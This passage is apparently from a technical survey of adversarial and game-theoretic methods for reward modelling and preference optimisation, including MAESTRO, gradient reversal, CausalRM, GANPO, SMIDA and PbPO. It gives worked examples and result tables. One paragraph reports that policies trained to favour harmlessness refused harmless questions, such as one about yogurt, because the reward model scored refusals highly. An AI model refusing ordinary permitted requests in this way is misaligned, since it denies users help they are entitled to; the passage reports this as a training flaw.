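Suppose the opponent's parameters start at (1, 1) and it samples a smaller batch of two trade-offs, (0.8, 0.2) with a payoff of 0.7 and (0.3, 0.7) with a payoff of 0.5. With the default step size of 0.1, the parameters become 0.995 and 1.006. The average weight on the first objective falls from 50% to 49.7%, so a single batch has little influence.

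Lee and colleagues prove that restricting the opponent to Dirichlet distributions with parameters between 0.001 and 100 changes the worst case only slightly. With two objectives, the difference is at most about $0.14L$, where $L$ bounds how fast the return changes with the trade-off. They acknowledge that the worst Dirichlet distribution can still change abruptly during training, although spreading the probability reduces the effect.

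Lee and colleagues also prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return at every trade-off is within $\varepsilon$ of the min-max optimum. This does not show that training finds such a policy, and there is no convergence theorem for the alternating updates. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the policy is also optimal under any fixed distribution of trade-offs, so the result does not justify using an opponent. The opponent's payoffs compare each score with the others in the batch to keep an objective with larger scores from dominating. Because of this comparison, Lee and colleagues describe the opponent's update as a heuristic rather than an exact gradient.

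The experiments used Llama 2 7B, trained on two datasets of user questions and one of Reddit posts to summarise. The table gives returns for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, one of the question datasets, averaged over five runs with eleven trade-offs. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups train several models and average their parameters. Rewards-in-Context fine-tunes one model on responses labelled with their scores, and Panacea trains one model on a fixed distribution of trade-offs. Each figure for the best-served trade-off is the worst return plus the reported gap.

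| Method | Worst-served trade-off | Average | Best-served trade-off | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.29 | 0.98 | 2.33 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 1.12 | 2.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 | 0.83 | 2.19 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 0.77 | 1.56 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.32 | 1.92 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO had the best worst case and the best average, but the methods differ in many other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of the opponent. In a better comparison, Lee and colleagues replaced the opponent with three fixed Dirichlet distributions on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. The distribution favouring even trade-offs was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs, with a modest advantage on the first and a large one on the second. This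 is good evidence that adapting the distribution can save developers from guessing it. But Lee and colleagues do not report how the distribution changed during training, and a fixed distribution between those tested, such as (2, 2), might have done as well.

The opponent helped less with summaries, where the objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the post. The two reward models ranked responses almost independently, so the opponent had little conflict to exploit. MAESTRO's worst return was −0.28, lower than Bone Soups' −0.18.

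### The cost to the average

Suppose 90% of users prefer answer A, 10% prefer answer B, and the policy can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to use one margin for everyone. The table shows the best margin under four objectives.

| Objective | Margin for A | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.20 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| Worst case within a group radius of 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.36 |
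| 80% average loss, 20% worst-group loss | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.27 | 0.42 |
| Worst-group loss | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In this example, unrestricted worst-group training doubles the average loss and leaves the policy with no preference between the answers. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative. They propose a parameter that trades worst-group performance against the average, but leave its tuning to future work. TPO's group radius has a similar effect. Here, a radius of 0.1 lowers the minority's loss by 0.69 and raises the average loss by only 0.04. If the prompt names the user's group, the policy can use a different margin for each group, and the conflict largely disappears.

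In the BeaverTails results, MAESTRO protected the worst case without lowering the average, but three of the four other methods had higher returns on the best-served trade-off. A developer whose users mostly want one extreme might therefore prefer a different method.

### Noisy groups and unavoidable losses

As with single pairs, a group's high loss may come from noisy labels. If one group labels its pairs at random, improving the other groups no longer lowers the worst-group objective once their losses are below 0.69. Exponential weights make this worse by shifting weight to the noisy group. With two groups, a loss gap of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the reliable group's weight falls from 50% to 0.7% after 100 steps.

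A radius around the training proportions prevents such extreme weights, and AdvShift's cap on class losses limits how fast a noisy class can gain weight. Neither method distinguishes groups with high loss due to noise from groups that training has neglected. Jian and Yang tested TPO with flipped labels, but they turned off the group weights for that experiment, so it does not show how an opponent would weight a noisy group.

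Low returns in MAESTRO can also be unavoidable because the best achievable return differs between trade-offs. Suppose the best possible responses score either 2 on one objective and 0 on the other, or 1.2 on both. A perfect policy then has a return of 2 at the extremes but only 1.2 at the even trade-off, so the opponent favours the even trade-off although the policy cannot improve there. Comparing scores within a batch does not remove this bias. In a batch with one response of each kind, the payoff is 0.79 at each extreme and 0.54 at the even trade-off.

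The reward model can also be wrong. On the Helpful and Harmless data, policies instructed to favour harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, because the reward model for harmlessness gave refusals high scores. Every method had this problem, and MAESTRO's opponent could not detect it because the opponent relies on the same scores.

A developer could distinguish loss caused by neglecting a group from unavoidable loss by comparing each group's loss with that of a policy trained on that group alone. The opponent would then put weight on the largest gap instead of the highest loss. None of these four methods does this, probably because of the compute required. For BeaverTails, training a separate policy for each of the eleven trade-offs took 102 GPU hours, more than eleven times as many as MAESTRO.

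## Discriminators that make representations alike

A reward model can learn a shortcut that works only in the training data, even when training gives a group more weight. Some adversarial methods therefore restrict what the model represents internally. A discriminator, usually a small network, takes the model's representation of a response and learns to predict an attribute such as the labeller's group, the labeller's objective or a spurious feature like length. The reward model is trained to make that prediction fail. If the representation no longer contains information about the group, the layers that compute the score cannot use that information.

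### Gradient reversal

Most of these methods rely on gradient reversal, which appeared in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) and, at greater length, in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015). Both papers are about domain adaptation, where a model learns from labelled data in a source domain and has to work in a target domain that has no labels.

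In a reward model, an encoder turns the prompt and response into a representation $h$, a reward head turns $h$ into a score, and the discriminator predicts the group from $h$. One training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes $h$ and passes it to the reward head and the discriminator.
2. The discriminator's parameters move to lower its own loss, so it predicts the group better.
3. The reward head's parameters move to lower the preference loss.
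4. The encoder receives a gradient from each. The one from the reward head arrives unchanged, but a layer in front of the discriminator multiplies the other by $-\lambda$. The encoder therefore moves to lower the preference loss and raise the discriminator's loss.

The objective is

$$\min_{\text{encoder, head}}\ \max_{\text{discriminator}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}.$$

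Suppose $h$ is a single number, 0.5, and the discriminator multiplies it by 2 to get a score of 1.0 for the correct group. The predicted probability of that group is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Ordinary training would raise $h$ and make the group easier to predict. If training could adjust $h$ directly, with $\lambda=1$ and a step size of 0.1, the reversed gradient would lower it to 0.446. The discriminator raises its multiplier to 2.013 in the same step, but its loss still rises to 0.34, so the group is slightly harder to predict from $h$.

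Gradient reversal updates every part at once, as does the rule that spirals outward in the length game. Ganin and colleagues state without proof that it converges to a saddle point, here a Nash equilibrium, but the results on GANs show that such convergence can fail. Outliers can also produce gradients large enough to make learning unstable. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020) mentions earlier work that clipped these gradients to prevent this.

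A representation is balanced if it has the same distribution in every group. Balance depends only on the encoder, while equilibrium also depends on the discriminator. In the length game, the answers match the golden ones whenever they reach the right length, so the game is balanced at that moment, but it isn't in equilibrium because the reward model keeps pushing them past that length. Training can also settle at an equilibrium without balance if the group helps to predict preferences and $\lambda$ is too small to outweigh that benefit.

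### When the discriminator fails

A discriminator that does no better than chance may be too weak to detect a difference between the groups. Suppose half of one group's responses have $h=-1$ and half have $h=1$, while all of the other group's have $h=0$. If the groups are of equal size, the best linear discriminator under the usual logistic loss gives every response a probability of one half, and the encoder receives no gradient from it. A discriminator that could square $h$ would identify every response's group.

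Ganin and colleagues therefore require the discriminator to be at least as flexible as the network that makes the final prediction. They also measure the difference between two sets of examples by training a separate classifier to tell them apart, using some of the examples for training and the rest for testing. If the classifier's error rate is $e$, the estimated distance is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 at chance, 0.8 at an error rate of 30% and 2 for a perfect classifier. Developers can run the same test on a finished encoder with a new, stronger classifier, since the original discriminator may have failed only because the encoder changed faster than the discriminator could learn.

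### The error that training cannot see

Even perfect balance does not ensure accurate predictions in the target domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, start from a bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out sampling error, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(c)\le\varepsilon_S(c)+\Delta+\varepsilon^*,\qquad \varepsilon^*=\min_{c'}\big[\varepsilon_S(c')+\varepsilon_T(c')\big].$$

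Here $\varepsilon_S(c)$ and $\varepsilon_T(c)$ are classifier $c$'s error rates in the source and target domains. The term $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the domains in how often any two of the available classifiers disagree.

To see why the bound holds, let $c^*$ be the classifier with the lowest combined error. In the target domain, $c$ can be wrong only where $c^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most $\Delta$ higher than in the source domain, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and $\Delta$ gives the bound.

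Training lowers $\varepsilon_S$ using the source labels, and the discriminator helps lower $\Delta$. But $\varepsilon^*$ depends on target labels, which are unavailable during training, and changing the representation can increase $\varepsilon^*$.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the correct label is "yes" above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the correct label is "yes" below 1.5. A classifier that answers "yes" only between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right in both domains. If an encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no discriminator can tell them apart. But "yes" is now correct above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target. Any classifier's two error rates therefore add up to 100%, so one that is perfect on the source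 is always wrong on the target.

The same thing can happen with preferences. If the labelled prompts ask for detail and the new ones ask for brevity, a representation that keeps the answer's length but hides which of the two the prompt asked for would lead the reward model to score long answers higher for both sets of prompts.

Matching representations also forces errors when the label shares differ between domains. Suppose 70% of source answers and 40% of target answers are acceptable. If the representation has the same distribution in both domains, a classifier that uses it accepts the same share of answers in each, so its source and target error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which only match representations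 and minimise source error are fundamentally flawed when the label shares differ. Pairwise training can avoid this problem because the order of the two responses is arbitrary, so each label can be made equally common in every domain.

Matching representations sometimes does more harm than the shift itself. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives an example where matching does worse than random guessing, although ordinary training on the source domain would have worked on the target.

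### When labellers write their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, test gradient reversal on a form of confounding that arises when labellers write the prompts they judge. Labellers who assess harmlessness tend to write prompts that invite harmful answers, while those who assess helpfulness ask for assistance. A reward model can then confuse the type of prompt with the labeller's objective, which matters when a labeller with one objective judges responses to the other type of prompt.

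The experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with synthetic labels that Siththaranjan and colleagues had added for the opposite objective. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, half for each objective, and the share of pairs whose prompt type matched the objective ranged from 50% to 100%. At 50%, the two are unrelated. Llama 3 8B supplied fixed embeddings of the text, and three reward models processed them with small networks:

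- The base model takes the objective as an extra input.
- The multi-head model computes one shared representation and has a separate reward head for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a discriminator that predicts the objective from the shared representation, and trains the encoder against it by gradient reversal.

The table shows accuracy on new pairs, averaged over five runs. In mismatched pairs, the prompt type does not match the objective.

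| Matching pairs in training | Base, mismatched | Multi-head, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Multi-head, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
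| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

The discriminator helped most when mismatched training pairs were scarce but not absent. When 90% of training pairs matched, it raised accuracy on mismatched pairs by 2.6 percentage points. Doubling the mismatched training pairs from 3,000 to 6,000 raised the multi-head model's accuracy by a similar 2.3 points.

With 100% matching pairs, the discriminator did not help. The helpfulness head is then never trained on a label for a prompt that invites harm, so training provides no information about $\varepsilon^*$. Accuracy on matched pairs did not fall, so a held-out sample of the training data would not have revealed the failure.

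With 50% matching pairs, the objective is unrelated to the text, so the discriminator has no real signal to learn, yet accuracy still rose by 0.8 points. Part of the gain in the other rows may therefore come from general regularisation rather than from hiding the prompt type.

Hiding the prompt type can also remove information that preferences depend on. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the ideal response length differs between summaries and creative writing. If one group of labellers mostly asked for summaries and the other for stories, an encoder that completely fooled the discriminator would hide whether a prompt was for a summary or a story.

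The method requires knowledge of each labeller's objective, which is rarely recorded. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think better data collection matters more than a better architecture. They recommend assigning prompts to labellers at random where possible and asking labellers to explain their choices.

### CausalRM

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which needs no record of groups, objectives or spurious features. It splits the representation into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512. The reward head reads only the causal part. An adversary tries to predict from the non-causal part which response labellers preferred, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to prevent this. Other loss terms limit the information in each part and require that the original embedding can be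 reconstructed from the two parts together.

The adversary acts on the non-causal part of the representation, so it does not remove shortcuts from the causal part. In one test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones, so the phrase alone predicts 80% of preferences. If the encoder stored the phrase in the non-causal part, the adversary would use it to predict preferences, and gradient reversal would push it out. The reconstruction term would then favour storing it in the causal part, where the reward head can use it. The objective does not distinguish the phrase from a sign of quality, because both predict preferences in the training data.

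CausalRM nevertheless did well in this test, in which 30% of the responses contained the phrase. The table also gives accuracy on mathematical solutions without the phrase. InfoRM is an earlier method that compresses the representation without splitting it.

| Reward model | Phrase test, same dataset | Phrase test, other datasets | Mathematics, same datasets | Mathematics, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
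| Standard | 59.2% | 53.9% | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.5% |
| CausalRM without the adversary | 67.3% | 57.2% | 67.0% | 81.5% |
| CausalRM without the limit on the non-causal part | 63.9% | 59.0% | 64.0% | 81.6% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 61.2% | 70.1% | 85.6% |

Without the adversary, CausalRM was about as accurate as InfoRM, so splitting the representation achieved little by itself. Removing the limit on information in the non-causal part also hurt performance considerably, although the reward head never reads that part. The extra losses therefore probably help by changing how the underlying language model trains, since it is fine-tuned too. This would explain the good results without assuming that the method isolated the true causes of preferences.

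Yang and colleagues' test with edited solutions is better evidence that CausalRM relies on relevant features. When they replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard reward model.

The adversary is linear, so its failure would show only that no weighted sum of the non-causal numbers predicts preferences. Accuracy was stable when the adversary's weight in the objective was between 0.01 and 0.1, but fell at 0.2.

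Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to a reversible transformation. The theorem assumes that the data come from several environments that differ only in their spurious factors, and that the learned representation has the same distribution in every environment. CausalRM's training algorithm uses no environment labels and does not enforce this condition, so the theorem does not show that the trained reward model has found the causal factors.

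### GANPO

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GANPO, which uses discriminators to keep a policy close to its reference policy. A KL penalty compares the probabilities of tokens, so it can be large for two responses with almost the same meaning. GANPO compares internal representations instead, on the theory that these reflect meaning better.

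The policy and the reference policy process the same responses from the preference dataset. One discriminator compares their final hidden states on preferred responses, and another compares them on rejected responses. Each training step updates the discriminators and then the policy, which minimises DPO's loss plus a penalty for being distinguishable from the reference policy.

The output layer turns the final hidden states directly into token probabilities, so if that layer stayed fixed and the states matched exactly on every response, the policy would have learned nothing from the preferences. The penalty is less strict because it compares distributions, but training still has to compromise between balance and DPO's loss.

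Jiang and colleagues prove that the penalty measures a true divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The proof assumes an optimal discriminator chosen from all possible functions, but the actual discriminators are small networks trained with a different loss from the one in the proof. For example, the discriminator for preferred responses also learns to score the policy's representations of these responses above the reference policy's representations of rejected ones. The policy's loss has no term that opposes this, so the training is not the zero-sum game that Jiang and colleagues describe. They also don't prove that the alternating updates converge.

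The table shows how the choice of discriminator affected length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for a Gemma 2 policy with two billion parameters.

| Discriminator | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 27.79% |
| Fixed squared distance | 27.03% |
| Small feed-forward network | 27.52% |
| Transformer | 29.69% |

Only the transformer, which reads the whole sequence, improved on DPO. This fits the theory that a weak discriminator misses differences, but AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so gaps of one or two points could be noise. Other experiments give the gain some support. GANPO added 1.5 points to DPO with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and it improved SimPO, a preference loss that needs no reference policy, by 0.7 points with Gemma and 2.2 with Llama. For Gemma, GANPO added less than 4% to DPO's training time but about 50% to SimPO's.

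Jiang and colleagues tested robustness to noisy sampling, not to new users. As they raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, GANPO followed formatting instructions more reliably than DPO. The penalty covers only responses in the dataset, so it does not directly constrain the new responses a policy produces after it drifts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can also inherit flaws in the reference policy's representations.

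### Identifying the spurious features

A discriminator can remove only what its labels describe, and CausalRM's objective does not specify which features are spurious. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, study when spurious features can be identified from the data. They assume that hidden variables, some of them spurious, generate each text, and they prove two identification results.

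The first result requires a measured stand-in for the spurious feature, such as response length. It defines the non-spurious variables as the largest set that is independent of this stand-in. If the distribution of the spurious variables changes enough with the stand-in, a model that exactly reproduces the data distribution recovers the non-spurious variables up to a reversible transformation. Two values of the stand-in, such as short and long, can be enough.

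The independence requirement can be strict enough to remove features that people care about. If longer answers really are more complete, completeness depends on length and counts as spurious, so the reward model loses it. Good qualities are often correlated too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction following in UltraFeedback.

The theorem also requires a one-to-one map from the hidden variables to the observed data. No such map exists for text, because the hidden variables are continuous and the set of possible texts is countable. The result can therefore hold only approximately for language models.

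The second result needs no stand-in but relies on differences between labellers. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables and that the weights vary enough between labellers. The variables that all labellers share are then identifiable. These are the non-spurious ones only if every labeller cares about every non-spurious variable and no spurious variable influences them all. For example, length is counted as a genuine preference if all labellers favour long answers, and truthfulness is excluded if even one labeller ignores it.

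Ng and colleagues implement the first result with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a few variables and learns to reconstruct the text from them. A penalty discourages dependence between the non-spurious variables and the stand-in, and a reward model then trains on those non-spurious variables alone. The method has no discriminator to train against, so it cannot cycle as gradient reversal can. But the loss is not convex, and the theorem does not show that training finds the right solution. On synthetic data that satisfied the assumptions, the recovered and true variables predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

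They also tested the method on shoe reviews. In training, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the tests weakened or reversed this pattern. Across these tests, the method's lowest accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for an ordinary reward model trained on BERT embeddings. For a reward model that used all of the autoencoder's variables, including the spurious ones, the lowest accuracy was 55%. Replacing the BERT embeddings with the autoencoder's variables therefore accounted for 24 of the 29 points of improvement, and removing the spurious variables added the other five.

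## Games with a proved equilibrium or regret bound

Gradient reversal has no general proof of convergence, and most other methods so far have one only for a simplified version of their game. Much stronger results are possible when the players choose probabilities directly instead of network weights and a penalty keeps each player near a fixed starting point. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) derives a formula for the only equilibrium of such a game and proves that a simple algorithm reaches it.

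### A game with a formula for its equilibrium

The game searches for comparisons that a preference model gets wrong, so that people can label them. A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. Formenti and colleagues train five such models on separate data and measure how much their estimates vary, on the theory that the estimates vary most where the models have learned least.

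Two language models then play. The Leader reads the prompt and writes a response. The Follower reads both and writes an alternative. The Follower is rewarded when the five models disagree about the pair, and the Leader when they agree. If $u(x,y,y')$ is the disagreement about responses $y$ and $y'$, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(x,y,y')\big]+\tau_L\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\tau_F\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega\,\|\,\omega_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

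Here $\pi$ is the Leader's policy and $\omega$ the Follower's, and each has its own reference policy and penalty weight.

The Follower sees the Leader's actual response, so it faces a separate problem for each one. That problem is the RLHF objective with disagreement as the reward, and its solution has the same form:

$$\omega^*(y'\mid x,y)\propto\omega_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)\,e^{u(x,y,y')/\tau_F}.$$

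Let $V(x,y)=\tau_F\log\sum_{y'}\omega_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)\,e^{u(x,y,y')/\tau_F}$ be the most that the Follower can achieve against response $y$, after its penalty. The Leader treats this as a cost, which gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-V(x,y)/\tau_L}.$$

Suppose each player has two possible responses, equally likely under its reference policy. If the Leader writes A, the Follower's two responses cause disagreement of 0 and 0.4. If the Leader writes B, both cause 0.25. With both penalty weights at 0.1, the Follower answers A with the 0.4 response 98% of the time. Expected disagreement minus the Follower's penalty is then 0.33 for A and 0.25 for B, so the Leader writes B 70% of the time, even though A would cause less disagreement on average if the Follower used its reference policy.

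The penalties make the equilibrium unique because KL divergence is strictly convex. If two different policies tied for best, a mixture of them would have their average payoff but less than their average penalty, so it would beat both. Without penalties, an equilibrium exists by Sion's theorem, but there may be several. For example, a Leader with two responses of equal payoff could mix them in any proportion.

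This game also lacks the usual cause of cycling. The Follower's best reply to a response does not depend on how often the Leader writes that response, so the Follower never has to undo its progress when the Leader's policy changes. In the length game, by contrast, the reward model's best deduction changed whenever the policy's answers did.

The algorithm, SMIDA, stores a probability for every possible response and updates both players at each step. Formenti and colleagues prove that its last iterate converges to the equilibrium at a linear rate if the step sizes $\eta_L$ and $\eta_F$ satisfy $0<\eta_L\tau_L<\eta_F\tau_F\le1$. When $\eta_F\tau_F=1$, the Follower reaches its exact best reply in one step. If a problem is small enough to store, one could therefore compute the formulas directly, so SMIDA is mainly useful as a template for training networks.

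### From stored probabilities to language models

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens, so no computer can store a probability for each. The practical version, DEEP-SMIDA, updates the weights of two Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters each. As with the earlier games, the convergence theorem assumes that the probabilities are updated directly, so it does not apply to DEEP-SMIDA.

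In preliminary runs, training was very sensitive to the learning rates and often became unstable. Gradually raising the learning rates in the usual way did not fix this. Formenti and colleagues then started both players at the same rate and, over 50 steps, raised the Follower's rate to 2.5 times the Leader's.

The trained policies are probably far from the equilibrium. The penalty weights were 0.0005, and disagreement is measured from 0 to 1. A Follower that wrote only the most contentious 1% of its reference policy's replies would incur a penalty of 0.0023, so the equilibrium Follower would choose extreme replies. Average disagreement after 500 training steps was only 0.056. Formenti and colleagues do not measure the distance to the equilibrium. They could measure it on a task with a short list of permitted responses, where the formulas are easy to compute.

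### More errors per response, fewer per label

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied the "true" preferences in the experiments. The five preference models' average prediction was wrong on 24.3% of held-out pairs, rising to 40.6% for the tenth of pairs on which the models disagreed most. Disagreement is therefore a useful but imperfect sign of error. An average prediction close to 50% was a better sign but would make a poor objective, because the Follower could achieve it by copying the Leader's response.

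The table compares the starting policies with the trained ones. The threshold is the level of disagreement that 10% of the starting policies' pairs exceed. The 44% figure is 4.4% divided by 10%.

| | Starting policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs above the threshold | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Pairs the ensemble gets wrong | 34.3% | 19.4% |
| Pairs above the threshold that it gets wrong, as a share of all pairs | 4.4% | 9.6% |
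| Error rate among pairs above the threshold | about 44% | 29.7% |

Training more than doubled the number of detectable errors per generated pair but lowered the number per label. To find 96 errors, a developer would need about 1,000 pairs and 320 labels with the trained policies, or 2,200 pairs and 220 labels with the starting policies. Labels usually cost more than generated text, so filtering the starting policies' responses looks better. The difference per label is smaller for clear errors, where the true preference is stronger than 80 to 20. These make up about 22% of the trained policies' pairs above the threshold and 26% of the starting policies'.

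Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on the errors they found, so it is unknown whether doing so would make those models more robust. Bukharin and colleagues retrained on their attacker's responses, and the resulting reward model withstood longer policy training.

### Opponents that choose a plausible reward function

In other games, the opponent chooses the reward function from those that fit the preference data. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) proves a regret bound for one such game, PbPO, which collects new labels during training.

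The opponent chooses from a confidence set, which contains every reward function whose log-likelihood on the labels so far is within $\zeta$ of the highest. Suppose labellers preferred A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting reward margin is 1.0, and with $\zeta=2$ the opponent can choose any margin from about 0.56 to 1.46. With 1,000 comparisons and the same share preferring A, the range narrows to about 0.85 to 1.14.

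Writing $J(\pi,r)$ for policy $\pi$'s average reward under $r$ and $\mathcal{R}_k$ for the confidence set in round $k$, the new policy is

$$\pi_k=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_k}\ J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_{k-1},r).$$

The policy therefore changes only in ways that improve on the previous policy under every plausible reward function. This restriction could prevent it from ever producing unfamiliar responses, so a separate exploring policy generates responses unlike those in the earlier data. Each round adds a label comparing one of these responses with one from the previous policy.

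Jia assumes that rewards are linear, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features and $\theta$ holds their weights. One comparison then provides information about every response with similar features, so the amount to learn depends on $d$ and not on the number of possible responses. Jia also assumes realisability, meaning that some choice of $\theta$ reproduces the true reward exactly.

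Regret here is the total shortfall over all $K$ rounds, compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ under the true reward $r^*$. Jia proves that, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi^*,r^*)-J(\pi_k,r^*)\big]\ \lesssim\ \kappa\,d\,\sqrt{K}.$$

The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. Jia also proves that no algorithm can guarantee a total shortfall below the order of $d\sqrt K$ for all linear rewards, so the upper bound is close to the best possible apart from $\kappa$.

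That factor is one divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible difference in reward. It is 9.5 when that difference is 2 and about 22,000 when it is 10. The factor grows because almost every labeller picks the same response when two differ greatly in quality, so it is hard to tell from the votes how large the difference is.

In one set of experiments, the reward model was a linear layer on 4,096 features from a frozen Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. If rewards differ by at most 2, the average shortfall can't exceed 2, and the bound drops below that only after about 380 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiments used 9,600 comparisons, in 300 rounds of 32.

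The bound covers the policy's own drift, since every round adds labels on new responses, but not a change of users, because the prompts come from one distribution and the labels follow one true reward throughout. Jia's corollary guarantees only that some policy in the run comes close to the best, not necessarily the final one.

The theorem assumes that each round solves the min-max problem exactly. The practical version replaces the confidence set with a penalty, so the reward model minimises

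$$J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_{k-1},r)-\beta\sum_n\log P_r(o_n),$$

where $P_r(o_n)$ is the probability that $r$ gives to the $n$-th label. The policy and the reward model then take alternating gradient steps. With a frozen backbone, the reward model's own problem is still convex, so this half of the game resembles the theory. The policy's half does not, and no theorem shows that the alternating steps converge.

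With $\beta=0$, the reward model did not learn effectively. Cheng and colleagues found a similar result when they removed the human pairs from their reward model's training data. Every positive $\beta$ that Jia tested led to steady improvement. The penalty is summed over all the labels, so the adversarial part of the objective has less relative weight as data accumulate, just as the confidence set would shrink.

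With Llama 2, PbPO averaged 57.1% on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 50.8% for online DPO and 49.9% for online PPO over the same number of rounds. GPT-4 supplied the labels. Performance was much worse when Jia trained the reward model on the labels alone, which is evidence that the adversarial term helps. The benchmarks have correct answers, so they give only indirect evidence of how well PbPO matches people's preferences.

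### A supervised loss in place of the opponent

With a fixed dataset, an opponent that chooses the reward can disappear from training altogether. Zhihan Liu and colleagues showed this in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), and Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, extend the approach. The game is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \mathcal{L}(r)+\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big),$$

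where $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual reward-model loss and $\pi'$ is a baseline policy. The opponent looks for a reward function that fits the labels but makes the policy look poor compared with the baseline. The weight $\eta$ sets how much the second aim counts.

Suppose first that the two players can swap their order without changing the outcome. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy $\pi_r$ for a reward $r$ satisfies $r=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\beta\log Z$, where $Z$ depends only on the prompt. This policy's average reward minus its KL penalty is exactly $\beta\log Z$. Subtracting the baseline's average reward cancels that term:

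$$\beta\log Z-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big].$$

Substituting the formula for $r$ into $\mathcal{L}(r)$ gives DPO's loss. The reference policy's contribution to the baseline term is a constant, so what remains is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses in the data, the second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those responses. The opponent could assign a low reward to a response that nobody compared, and the supervised term protects against this by keeping probability on responses labellers preferred.

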